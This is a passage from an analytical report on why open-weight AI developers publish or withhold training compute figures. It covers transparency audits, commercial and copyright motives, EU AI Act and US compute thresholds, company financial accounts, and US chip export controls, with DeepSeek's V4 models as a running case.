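The absence of IBM's Granite matters more for the headline result. Wan and colleagues gave Granite 3.3, an open-weight model, the point for disclosing a compute total. IBM supplied the information in a report to the Index, so it might not have counted as evidence under rules that favour technical reports. If it had counted, at least one open-weight release would have passed instead of none.

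### Signs of training chips on Hugging Face

Ríos and colleagues used a much larger sample, which avoids some of these selection problems, but they had to ask a simpler question. They took the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in early May 2026 and looked for any sign of the make of chip used to train them. Their software searched each model's card, any linked paper and any linked code repository. Some words counted as strong evidence and could end the search at once. If the software found only weaker evidence, a language model made the decision.

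Ríos and colleagues found signs of NVIDIA chips for 1,581 of 3,876 models, or 41%, and no sign of any chip for more than 40%. They believe nobody had systematically checked so many open-weight models for this information before.

CUDA, the name of NVIDIA's software for running computations on its GPUs, was one of the words that counted as strong evidence. Developers often mention CUDA in instructions for using a finished model. Google, for example, could train a model entirely on its own TPUs and still publish sample code that runs it on an NVIDIA GPU. The word can even appear in code for AMD GPUs, because PyTorch, the most widely used software for training language models, keeps the name in its commands when it runs on them.

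The lists of strong evidence for other chipmakers have the same problem. Intel's includes OpenVINO, a toolkit for running models, and Amazon's includes Inferentia, a chip designed to run them. Huawei's includes "Ascend", so a search today could wrongly count DeepSeek's code for serving V4.1-Flash on Ascend chips as evidence of how DeepSeek trained the model.

Mistakes of this kind make disclosure look more common than it is. The search could also miss real disclosures, since it did not cover company announcements or papers that the model's page did not link to. Ríos and colleagues note that some information about training hardware appears only in Chinese-language announcements. The study does not estimate the size of either kind of error.

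Even a correct match identifies only the make of chip, which is partial disclosure at best. The share of popular models with direct disclosure is therefore probably far below the share with some sign of a chip. Ríos and colleagues published their code and data, so other researchers could repeat the count without treating CUDA as evidence of training.

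## Commercial reasons for publishing or withholding

Audits can count the figures that developers leave out but can't establish why they do so. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023), OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons for omitting training compute, along with the model's size, hardware, data and training method. It planned to share more technical details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

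No developer of open-weight models appears to have made a comparable statement about training compute, though one could have gone unnoticed in a forum or on a help page. Mistral has come closest. When dkgaraujo asked in the Hugging Face discussion *Training data?* what data an early model had used, Mistral replied that it could not share "details about the training and the datasets" because the field was so competitive. On a help page, Mistral also lists "training logic and resources" among the assets it keeps private to protect its intellectual property. "Resources" might include compute, but the page answers a question about datasets.

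An open-weight developer would find it hard to use OpenAI's safety argument, because the weights are far more useful to a malicious user than the training compute figure. OpenAI did not repeat the argument for gpt-oss, and it published the number of GPU-hours used to train the model. That training took about a tenth of the highest estimate for GPT-4's compute, so OpenAI may object only to disclosing figures for its leading models.

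Some companies told Wan and colleagues why they declined to report on their transparency. One did not consider itself an AI developer, one thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company selling to businesses, and one said its team was too busy. The argument about business customers is weak, since the three highest scorers in the researchers' index (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses.

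For the other developers, the reasons have to be inferred from what they publish and what they leave out.

### What rivals could learn

A FLOP total could help a competitor estimate how much data a model was trained on, just as the FLOP estimate for gpt-oss-120b gave a range of token counts. The competitor would also need the number of active parameters, which it would have to guess for a closed model such as GPT-4. Open-weight models make that number public, so anyone can estimate the token count from the FLOP total, or the reverse. A developer of such a model that wants to hide the size of its dataset has to withhold both figures, as Mistral did.

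Google and Alibaba publish token counts for their open models, so they can't be keeping the FLOP total secret. They withhold chip time, which would show how efficiently they train and help outsiders estimate the cost.

A competitor who knew both the FLOP and the GPU-hours of a training run could calculate how much work the developer got from each chip, but would not know how to match it. DeepSeek described its methods for training V4 at length but omitted the speed they achieved. If it had mainly wanted to protect its efficiency, it would have had more reason to withhold the methods.

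Denain and Wu suggest that competitors probably care more about knowing which ideas work. Most research compute goes into finding that out, so a company that can learn it from others needs fewer experiments of its own. It can do so by reading papers, hearing rumours, studying a rival's model or learning that something is possible. A compute total for the final run reveals little about the experiments behind it, but competitors can learn from an unusually low total that a method that needs less compute exists. This argument implies that developers should be most reluctant to publish their lowest figures, yet they often advertise them.

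### Costs, comparisons and effort

Developers might also withhold compute figures to keep customers and investors from working out their costs. But outsiders can roughly estimate the cost of a final training run without those figures. For example, Alibaba has published no GPU-hours for Qwen3-32B, yet *AI's Never Just One Thing* estimates that its training cost $16 million, assuming it cost about as much per token as Ai2's Olmo model of similar size. Counting operations instead gives about $10 million, assuming 40% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour. Ai2's costs include post-training and idle chips, which probably explains much of the difference.

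There is also little sign that customers use such information to bargain. Z.ai (Zhipu) disclosed its research spending when it listed in January 2026. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that it has since roughly doubled the average price it charges developers for model access, while token usage has grown more than fortyfold. This is weak evidence, because a company's total research spending reveals little about the cost of any one model.

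A more plausible reason for withholding compute figures is fear of unfavourable comparisons. Meta's 30.84 million GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B looked excessive after DeepSeek published 2.79 million for V3. Meta's next release, Llama 4, came with much less detail but still included GPU-hours, and the 2.38 million for its Maverick model compared well with V3's total. Withholding GPU-hours also prevents only some comparisons. Ai2 compared Olmo 3 with Qwen3-32B by the number of training tokens, which required no information about Alibaba's chips.

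Compiling the figures takes work that may not bring in any sales. Wan and colleagues gave companies four weeks to report on 100 indicators, and up to two more on request, so they could collect information from different teams and decide what to release. A company that rents its chips may also have to ask the cloud provider for energy and water figures. Total GPU-hours are much easier to produce. Alibaba must already have its totals, since it publishes ratios between them. The effort may therefore explain why few developers report energy use or total research compute, but it is a poor explanation for missing GPU-hours.

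Developers may also get little credit for the figures they publish. *AI's Never Just One Thing* lists Gemma 3 among the models whose dataset size is unknown, although Google published the model's token counts.

IBM and Writer earned every compute point in the index despite these reasons to withhold it. Wan and colleagues found two groups among developers with open flagship models. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 out of 100 across all topics, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. They concluded that the scores mostly reflect how much each company prioritizes transparency. Commercial pressure can still matter, but companies in the same market respond to it differently. IBM may also have less to lose from disclosure, because its model is small and cheap to train compared with the largest developers' models.

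### Selective disclosure

Developers can advertise the training cost of a good model that was cheap to train and withhold the cost of a mediocre one that was expensive. If they do this, published figures will be lower than the true average, and anyone who budgets from them will underestimate how much they need to spend.

Developers can also be selective about which part of the training they report. All three costs in this table are accurate for the stage they cover, but earlier stages account for most of the cost of the finished model:

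| Model | Published cost | Stage covered | Cost with earlier stages | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker | $7,800 | Last round of fine-tuning | About $443,000 | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $294,000 | Everything after V3's base model | $5.86 million | 5% |
| MiniMax-M1 | $534,700 | Reinforcement learning | At least $3.0–4.5 million | At most 12–18% |

The Chinese company Weibo built VibeThinker, a small model for coding and similar tasks, on two of Alibaba's models. *AI's Never Just One Thing* estimates that the general-purpose base model cost $410,000 and that adapting it to mathematics cost another $25,000. The cost range for MiniMax-M1 adds its continued pre-training, priced at the same rate per GPU-hour as the reinforcement learning, but not its original pre-training.

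Reporting the cost of a single stage is not necessarily misleading. Weibo did not pay for Alibaba's training, and another company starting from the same open model would not have to either. By contrast, the US start-up Arcee's figure of under $20 million for Trinity-Large, a model with 400 billion parameters, covers data and staff as well as compute.

Alibaba's choices fit the theory of selective disclosure best, since it withholds GPU-hours for pre-training but publishes ratios that show a saving.

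DeepSeek's record fits less well. It published GPU-hours for V3 but not for V4-Pro, which took about three times as much pre-training compute. Publishing the V4-Pro figure would have weakened DeepSeek's reputation for training models for under $6 million. But DeepSeek also withheld GPU-hours for V4-Flash, which took about a quarter less compute than V3. It may have thought that publishing the figure for one V4 model would draw attention to the missing figure for the other.

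Developers do not publish only low compute figures. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, about ten times what the Technology Innovation Institute had reported for Falcon-180B, the institute's largest model. A high figure can also be good publicity for a developer that wants to show it can train at a scale few others can afford. *AI's Never Just One Thing* argues that the largest companies benefit when people think AI has to be expensive, because those companies control most of the computing resources. If developers publish whichever figures suit what they are selling, the published figures could be unrepresentatively high or low.

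To confirm that developers disclose training compute selectively, researchers would need figures that developers did not choose to publish, such as those they give to courts, regulators or investors. Researchers could then compare these with the voluntarily published figures for models of similar ability. If the withheld figures were consistently higher, selective disclosure would be the likely explanation.

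Knowing how many GPU-hours DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Flash would help explain why it withheld the figure. At V3's efficiency, pre-training would have taken about 2.0 million GPU-hours. If the true figure is close to that, DeepSeek had no reason to be embarrassed by it and must have withheld it for some other reason. If it is far higher, the chips ran inefficiently and selective disclosure becomes a better explanation.

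### What company accounts reveal

MiniMax and Z.ai gave investors a kind of figure that developers almost never put in technical reports: how much they spend on research computing as a whole. In its draft listing document, MiniMax reports how much it paid for cloud services for training:

| Period | Cloud services for training | Share of research and development spending | Multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
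| 2023 | $47.2 million | 68% | More than 13 |
| 2024 | $140.6 million | 74% | 4.6 |
| January to September 2025 | $142.4 million | 79% | 2.7 |

The $534,700 that MiniMax advertised for M1 is 0.4% of what it spent on training services in the first nine months of 2025. That spending covers the training of released models, experiments with model designs, early prototypes and large-scale evaluation, and it includes video and speech models.

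The accounts also allow a rough estimate of how many chips MiniMax was using. If all of the 2025 spending went on GPUs at $1.50 to $3.00 per hour, the range Denain and Wu assume, it would have paid for 47 million to 95 million GPU-hours, or between 7,000 and 14,000 GPUs running continuously for nine months. By comparison, M1's reinforcement learning used 512 GPUs for three weeks.

MiniMax attributes the fall in its ratio of training spending to revenue partly to more efficient training, but the accounts do not establish this. From the first nine months of 2024 to the same period of 2025, spending on training services rose by 38% and revenue by 175%, so the ratio would have fallen even if efficiency had not changed.

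Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each released model to find the share of spending that went to final runs, since neither company gives these costs in its accounts. They took FLOP estimates from Epoch AI's database, converted them to GPU-hours at an assumed utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training, and multiplied by the rental price. They also assumed that a company pays for a model's development about three months before releasing it. For MiniMax, they compared spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in 2025.

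The largest uncertainty for MiniMax comes from one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost $18 million to train, but the true cost could plausibly be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. The 22.6% result therefore depends heavily on a model about which MiniMax has published little.

Denain and Wu say that MiniMax spent $141 million, which matches the accounts for calendar year 2024, but the accounts give about $180 million for the twelve months they describe. They probably used the correct amount to calculate the final runs' share of spending. They put Hailuo 02's $18 million at about 40% of the cost of all the final runs, which implies a total of about $45 million. That is 25% of $180 million, which is much closer to their published share than 32%, the result using $141 million.

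The comparison probably overstates the share of Z.ai's research spending that went to final runs. The $216 million covers only fees it paid to other companies for computing, but Z.ai also owns and leases some equipment. Counting research on those machines would raise total research spending and lower the share below 12.3%.

Z.ai's later accounts give less detail about compute, but they still show research and development spending rising. Its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* reports spending of 3.18 billion yuan, 45% more than in 2024. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) reports that the company attributed the increase to staff costs and to computing fees for developing new models. Z.ai spent another 2.13 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2026.

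An outsider can also estimate how much Z.ai's total compute spending grew, although the company's 2026 interim announcement gives that spending only as part of a ratio. Z.ai reports that revenue from its online services per yuan spent on compute rose about 14-fold in a year. The revenue itself rose 28-fold, so compute spending must have roughly doubled. That spending includes running models for customers as well as training. Research and development spending rose by only 34%, so serving customers probably accounts for much of the increase.

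In the same announcement, Z.ai gives investors enough information to estimate the training compute of a new model, GLM-5.3-Flash. It has 18 billion active parameters and a pre-training dataset on the scale of 30 trillion, presumably counted in tokens:

6 × 18 × 10^9 × 30 × 10^12 = 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about three quarters of the estimate for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It assumes that Z.ai trained on the whole dataset once.

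## Laws that use training compute and their effect on disclosure

Laws in the European Union and the United States impose extra duties on some AI developers based on training compute. None of the laws below requires a developer to publish its training compute. The EU requires many developers to give the figure to regulators, while the two US state laws use it only as a threshold.

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | What a developer above it must provide | Who receives it | Is the compute figure public? |
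|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 (indicative) | Documentation that includes training compute, training time and energy use | AI Office and national authorities, on request | No |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | A FLOP total and the method of estimating it | European Commission | No |
| US executive order (October 2023 to January 2025) | 10^26 | Information on training plans, security and safety tests | Commerce Department | No |
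| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | 10^26 | A report on each new model and, from large developers, a safety framework | The public | The law does not ask for it |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 | A safety framework, from large developers | The public | The law does not ask for it |

### What the EU AI Act asks for

The AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. Most of the models described so far qualify, but the two smallest Gemma 3 models fall below the compute threshold when estimated with the first formula. The Act applies wherever the developer is based, and offering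 a model as a free download can count as placing it on the EU market.

Developers of these models must write technical documentation. Annex XI of the Act requires it to include the compute used for training, the training time and the known or estimated energy use. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, and national authorities receive this documentation only if they ask for it. According to the Commission's *Article 53* page, they must keep it confidential. Companies that build products on a model receive a separate document. *Annex XII* lists what it must contain, including the model's intended tasks and release date but not training compute.

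The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning that it is among the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The notification should give the FLOP total to two significant figures and explain the estimate. Companies allocate compute in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pre-training starts.

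A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, but it has to prove this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, based on criteria that include the number of parameters and the size of the dataset, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Under the Act, the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, so the public could find out that a model is on the list without learning its compute.

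Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Its Model Documentation Form has entries for training compute, training time and energy, and indicates who should receive each one. The compute entries are for regulators. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing what they document but does not require it.

Meta refused to sign the Code, as PPC Land reported, but it is still subject to the documentation duty. The Commission expects companies that do not sign to show compliance in other ways and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

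### The exemption for open-source models

Developers of open-source models do not have to write the technical documentation or the document for companies that build on the model. To qualify, they must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model for free, and must publish its weights, architecture and information on how to use it. They may still sell optional services.

Some open-weight models do not qualify, because the Commission rejects licences that require companies with more than a certain number of users to get a separate agreement. Meta's Llama licences require this above 700 million monthly users, so Llama models probably do not qualify.

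The open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The European Commission states in its FAQ that developers must notify it of such models, even open-source ones. Developers of open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold have no duty to document training compute, but they still have to estimate it to know that their models are below the threshold.

The Act justifies the exemption on the grounds that open-source models ensure "high levels of transparency" if their weights, architecture and usage information are public. That reasoning does not hold for training compute. Mistral Large 3 probably qualifies for the exemption, because it has a standard open-source licence and the earlier estimates of its training compute are all below 10^25 FLOP, yet Mistral published neither a token count nor accelerator-hours.

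### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

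Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. This deadline applies to Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3. It probably also applies to DeepSeek-V3.2, because the Commission treats later training by the same company as part of the same model's lifecycle.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems but leaves the 10^25 threshold, the documentation duty and the open-source exemption unchanged. The Commission also keeps its power to prescribe how developers measure training compute, and using it could settle some disagreements over what to count.

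The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients. Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went especially to companies that had not joined voluntary talks or published a summary of their training data.

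In September, a Commission spokesman said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The AI Office may also have asked some companies for their training compute, but it would have to keep the answers confidential.

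### Thresholds in the United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the Commerce Department on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Epoch AI points out that the order did not count the compute used to generate synthetic data, whereas the EU does. A company could therefore have had a different correct total for the same model under each set of rules.

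California's SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. Developers must publish a report when they release a model above the threshold, and developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act has the same compute and revenue thresholds. Neither law requires developers to disclose a FLOP total, but a developer that publishes the report required in California in effect reveals that its model exceeds 10^26.

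The US thresholds are too high to explain the omissions described so far. Llama 3.1 405B has the largest total of any released open-weight model in the earlier tables, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 38% of 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites estimates that about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, but only two exceeded 10^26.

### Do thresholds discourage publication?

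A developer that publishes a total above 10^25 FLOP confirms that its model meets the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk. If the published total is just below the threshold, people may ask what the developer left out. If the developer publishes nothing, critics have only estimates, which it can dispute. Crossing the threshold affects developers of open-source models more than others because they also lose their open-source exemption.

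A published figure could also help others start a case. The Act lets a panel of independent scientists alert the Commission to a model, and lets companies that build on a model complain about its developer. Kumar and Manning suggest that the rules could even make companies less willing to release models above the threshold.

The timing of earlier omissions gives some reason to doubt that thresholds are the main cause of nondisclosure. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute in March 2023 and Mistral withheld Mistral 7B's in September, before the US order and the EU negotiators' agreement on the 10^25 threshold that December. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that its database had training compute values for only 44 of the 70 notable base models from 2023, so many developers were already leaving out the figure when these laws were new or did not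 yet exist.

Llama 3.1 405B is the clearest counterexample. In July 2024, days before the EU AI Act entered into force, Meta published a training compute total almost four times the Act's threshold. But publishing was less risky then than it would be now, because the Act's duties were still a year away. None of the later open-weight models described here has a pre-training estimate above 10^25 FLOP, so there is no second case to compare it with.

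If thresholds discouraged publication, developers with models close to 10^25 FLOP should be more secretive than those with models far below it. The table shows no such pattern:

| Model | Pre-training compute as a share of 10^25 FLOP | Compute figures published |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 380% | FLOP total and GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97% | None |
| Qwen3-32B | 69% | None |
| Apertus 70B | 67% | FLOP total and GPU-hours |
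| Llama 4 Scout | 41% | GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33% | GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25% | None |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | Chip count only |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22–30% | GPU-hours |

The threshold gave Google and Alibaba no reason to withhold training compute for these models, since a total would have shown that they were well below it. The strongest evidence that developers withhold compute because of legal thresholds is that DeepSeek stopped publishing GPU-hours as its largest model approached the threshold. However, it also withheld them for the much smaller V4-Flash.

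### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the Commission's counting rules

The first formula puts V4-Pro's pre-training compute 3% below the EU threshold. Adding the rough estimates for attention and the extra prediction module puts it about 7% above. The Commission's guidelines do not settle whether the model exceeds the threshold, and they are not legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

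The guidelines' formula, which is meant only for some dense models, multiplies 6 by a model's total parameters and its number of training tokens. Applying it to V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model, would give 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, 32 times the threshold.

The guidelines also appear to contain an error about attention. According to a footnote, a developer can ignore the compute used by attention if the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the input length in tokens. Every modern language model meets that condition, even with inputs of a million tokens. The footnote cites a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which instead applies the test to the width of the model's layers, typically in the thousands for a large model. By that stricter test, attention can add a lot of compute for long inputs.

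The permitted margin of error is much wider than V4-Pro's distance from the threshold. An estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP would be within 30% of any true total up to 1.26 × 10^25. Two engineers could therefore make acceptable estimates on opposite sides of the threshold. But the Commission expects developers to document their assumptions and count everything that contributed to the model's capabilities, so a developer could not use the margin to leave out post-training.

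Some of the Commission's other rules could raise or lower the total:

- Later training by the same company counts, so any post-training that DeepSeek did between the April preview and the August release of V4-Pro would raise the total.
- If a developer merges several trained versions of a model, the compute for each of them counts. This matters for V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek built partly from merged checkpoints.
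- Recomputing intermediate results to save memory, as in K2-V2's training, does not count.
- The exclusion of teacher models could remove much of the work on V4-Pro's specialists.

By the first formula, V4-Pro would have reached 10^25 FLOP with about 34 trillion tokens, one trillion more than DeepSeek used. DeepSeek may have chosen its token count to stay below the threshold, but it has not said so, and the closeness could be a coincidence. If DeepSeek wanted to keep outsiders from comparing V4-Pro with the threshold, withholding the token count would have made more sense than withholding GPU-hours. GPU-hours would not have shown whether the model crossed the threshold, because the uncertainty about utilisation is far greater than the 3% gap.

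### What regulators can find out anyway

The AI Office can demand a developer's compute figure whether or not it is public, and the Commission can fine the developer for an incorrect or incomplete answer. The Commission has also looked into ways to check the answers, and the study by Erben and colleagues covers how to verify declared training runs and detect undeclared ones.

Withholding a training compute figure from the public could still delay an investigation if the AI Office relies on public information to decide whom to ask. This would do little for DeepSeek, Google and Alibaba, because they publish active parameters and training tokens, which outsiders can use to estimate compute. It would help Mistral more, because outsiders cannot estimate the compute for Mistral Large 3 well. But Mistral's secrecy began before the threshold existed.

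The incentive could become stronger as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, unless the rules discourage releases. Epoch AI's median projection is that over 200 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030. More open-weight developers would then have to decide whether to publish a total above a legal threshold, unless lawmakers raise the thresholds. The European Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law.

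### Copyright

Copyright lawsuits give developers a different reason for secrecy, mainly about training data. In July 2023, a group of authors sued Meta, citing the first Llama paper's list of sources as evidence that Meta had trained on their books. Meta's Llama 2 paper appeared later that month without such a list. The timing suggests but does not prove that legal risk influenced Meta, and Meta had probably written most of the paper before the authors sued.

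A token count is much less useful to a copyright holder than a list of sources, because it doesn't identify whose text a developer used. A compute total is even less useful, because a copyright holder could use it only to estimate the token count.

Developers' choices mostly fit this ranking. Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta (since Llama 2) have published token counts but described their data only broadly. OpenAI gave GPU-hours for gpt-oss-120b but no exact token count, which would make sense if it considered the data more sensitive than the compute. Copyright could therefore plausibly explain why developers withhold data sources and perhaps token counts, but it is a poor explanation for why Google and Alibaba omit accelerator-hours.

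EU law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but has no similar requirement for training compute. Developers must also have a policy for complying with copyright law, and the open-source exemption covers neither the summary nor the policy. The European Commission explains that an open-source release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data. The same is true of compute.

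No developer appears to have named compute thresholds or copyright lawsuits as a reason for withholding training compute. OpenAI and Mistral cited competition, and OpenAI also cited safety. Companies would gain little from admitting a legal motive, so their silence is only weak evidence that they had none.

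## Export controls and rivalry between the United States and China

US export controls might explain why DeepSeek withheld GPU-hours for V4-Flash. The controls limit which AI chips Chinese companies can buy, and an analysis of the published weights suggests that DeepSeek used a restricted chip for both V4 models. Commercial pressure and the EU's compute threshold do not explain the omission well, since V4-Flash took less pre-training compute than V3. No Chinese developer appears to have cited export controls as its reason for withholding training compute, so outsiders can only infer this motive.

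### Which chips Chinese developers could buy

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The first rules limited how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, and NVIDIA designed the A800 and H800 to stay below the limit. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the controls from a Washington think tank, the limit was 600 gigabytes per second, while the A800 reached 400 and the H800 reached 300. The H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so the limit mainly slowed data exchange between chips.

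In October 2023, the US government restricted the A800 and H800 as well. That left the H20, a slower chip that NVIDIA designed for China. Caixin Global (2025) reports that in April 2025 the government told NVIDIA it needed a special licence even for the H20. In July, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said deliveries would resume.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security loosened its rules on chip exports to China in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has the bureau review licence applications case by case for the H200 and less advanced chips, under strict conditions. For example, total shipments of a chip to China cannot exceed half of what American customers have received. The bureau normally refuses licences for faster chips, including NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation, and for Chinese companies' operations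 in other countries.

Few H200s reached China at first. In July 2026, a Commerce Department official told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). NVIDIA then sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In mid-November it announced that it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan, adds that Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports and that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Washington approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a House of Representatives committee cited in CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000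 AI chips to China* (2026), but these approvals are a poor guide to what Chinese developers have.

Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries, until the bureau restricted this on 19 November. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. For an H200 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H200s. The cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3 would have been almost three times the limit.

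### What chip names and GPU-hours could reveal

A Chinese developer that names a restricted chip invites questions about how it obtained the chip. Even if it obtained the chip lawfully, answering could expose a supplier or a foreign data centre to investigation. DeepSeek has a particular reason for caution. Morales (2026), in *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List*, relayed a report that the US government had been about to add the company to the Entity List, whose members American exporters cannot supply without a licence. The stated grounds were support for China's military and intelligence operations, but the White House held off to avoid escalating tensions with China.

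Chinese developers could face problems in China for disclosing that they used an American chip, even one that US export rules allow. Beijing restricts imports of the H200 because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on US technology, and a developer that announces it trained on H200s confirms that it still depends on that technology.

Naming a Chinese chip carries other risks. In May 2025, the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American export rules. DeepSeek publishes active parameters and token counts, so if it also gave Ascend hours for a large run, anyone could calculate the speed Huawei's chips had achieved. Huawei's competitors and the US officials who set export controls would want that figure.

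GPU-hours can give away the chip even if the developer doesn't name it. V4-Pro's pre-training took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose DeepSeek had reported 3 million GPU-hours:

9.7 × 10^24 ÷ (3 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds) = 9.0 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip

That is 91% of the H800's 16-bit peak. V3 reached 35% by the same calculation, so readers would have concluded that DeepSeek had used a faster chip. A developer that wants to hide its hardware therefore has to withhold the chip-hours as well, but it can safely publish parameter and token counts. For V4, DeepSeek published the parameter and token counts but not the hardware or chip-hours.

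### From 2,048 H800s to an unnamed chip

DeepSeek reported training V2, V3 and R1 on NVIDIA H800s, and said it used 2,048 of them for V3. NVIDIA could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023. DeepSeek did not say when it acquired its chips, but readers had no reason to assume that it had broken the rules. MiniMax reported using 512 H800s in June 2025, well over a year after the US restricted them, so Chinese developers evidently still considered the chip safe to mention.

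DeepSeek stopped naming its training chips with V3.2 in December 2025. It did not name them for V4 either.

*DeepSeek-V4* reports tests of one software component on both NVIDIA GPUs and Huawei Ascend chips. The component speeds up mixture-of-experts models by letting chips exchange data while they compute. DeepSeek measured speedups of 1.5 to 1.73 times for ordinary use and up to 1.96 times for some other work, such as generating answers during reinforcement learning. It released the NVIDIA version of the code. The tests show that part of V4's software runs on Ascend, and they might suggest a role for Ascend in post-training, but DeepSeek does not say that it trained V4 on either platform.

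Other passages point towards NVIDIA chips. DeepSeek wanted its programs to match, bit for bit, versions handwritten in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system. Its text-generation code uses a memory feature for which DeepSeek cites NVIDIA's programming guide. This evidence is circumstantial, because a company can develop software on one kind of chip and run its largest jobs on another.

### Conflicting accounts of how DeepSeek trained V4

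36Kr attributed V4's delay partly to DeepSeek moving its training framework from NVIDIA to Ascend. An unnamed source told 36Kr of a "problem of re-adapting to chips" around the time of the failed training run in mid-2025. 36Kr's account, as translated by ChinaTalk, does not say that the move succeeded, so it does not establish that DeepSeek trained V4 on Ascend.

ChinaTalk concludes in its introduction that V4 "probably still relied on Nvidia GPUs", but a later passage states this as fact. It suspects that pressure to prove the worth of Chinese hardware led to the failed run. On this account, DeepSeek used both Chinese and NVIDIA chips, but only the NVIDIA chips produced the released model. A Chinese blogger quoted by ChinaTalk also thought that DeepSeek had trained V4 with NVIDIA's technology and designed it to run on Chinese chips.

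DeepSeek's public comments about Huawei are about running V4, not training it. When it released the model, DeepSeek blamed a shortage of high-end compute for V4-Pro's limited capacity and said it expected to cut prices once Huawei shipped its Ascend 950 systems in volume. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, citing two unnamed people, reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter. If they are right, DeepSeek was still waiting for those chips months after releasing V4, so it is unlikely to have trained the model mostly on Ascend chips.

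Later experiments cannot show which chips DeepSeek used to pre-train V4. Anyone, including Huawei's researchers, can download the model's weights and continue training them on Ascend chips, but success would show only that Ascend can handle post-training for a model of this size.

### Chip fingerprints in the weights

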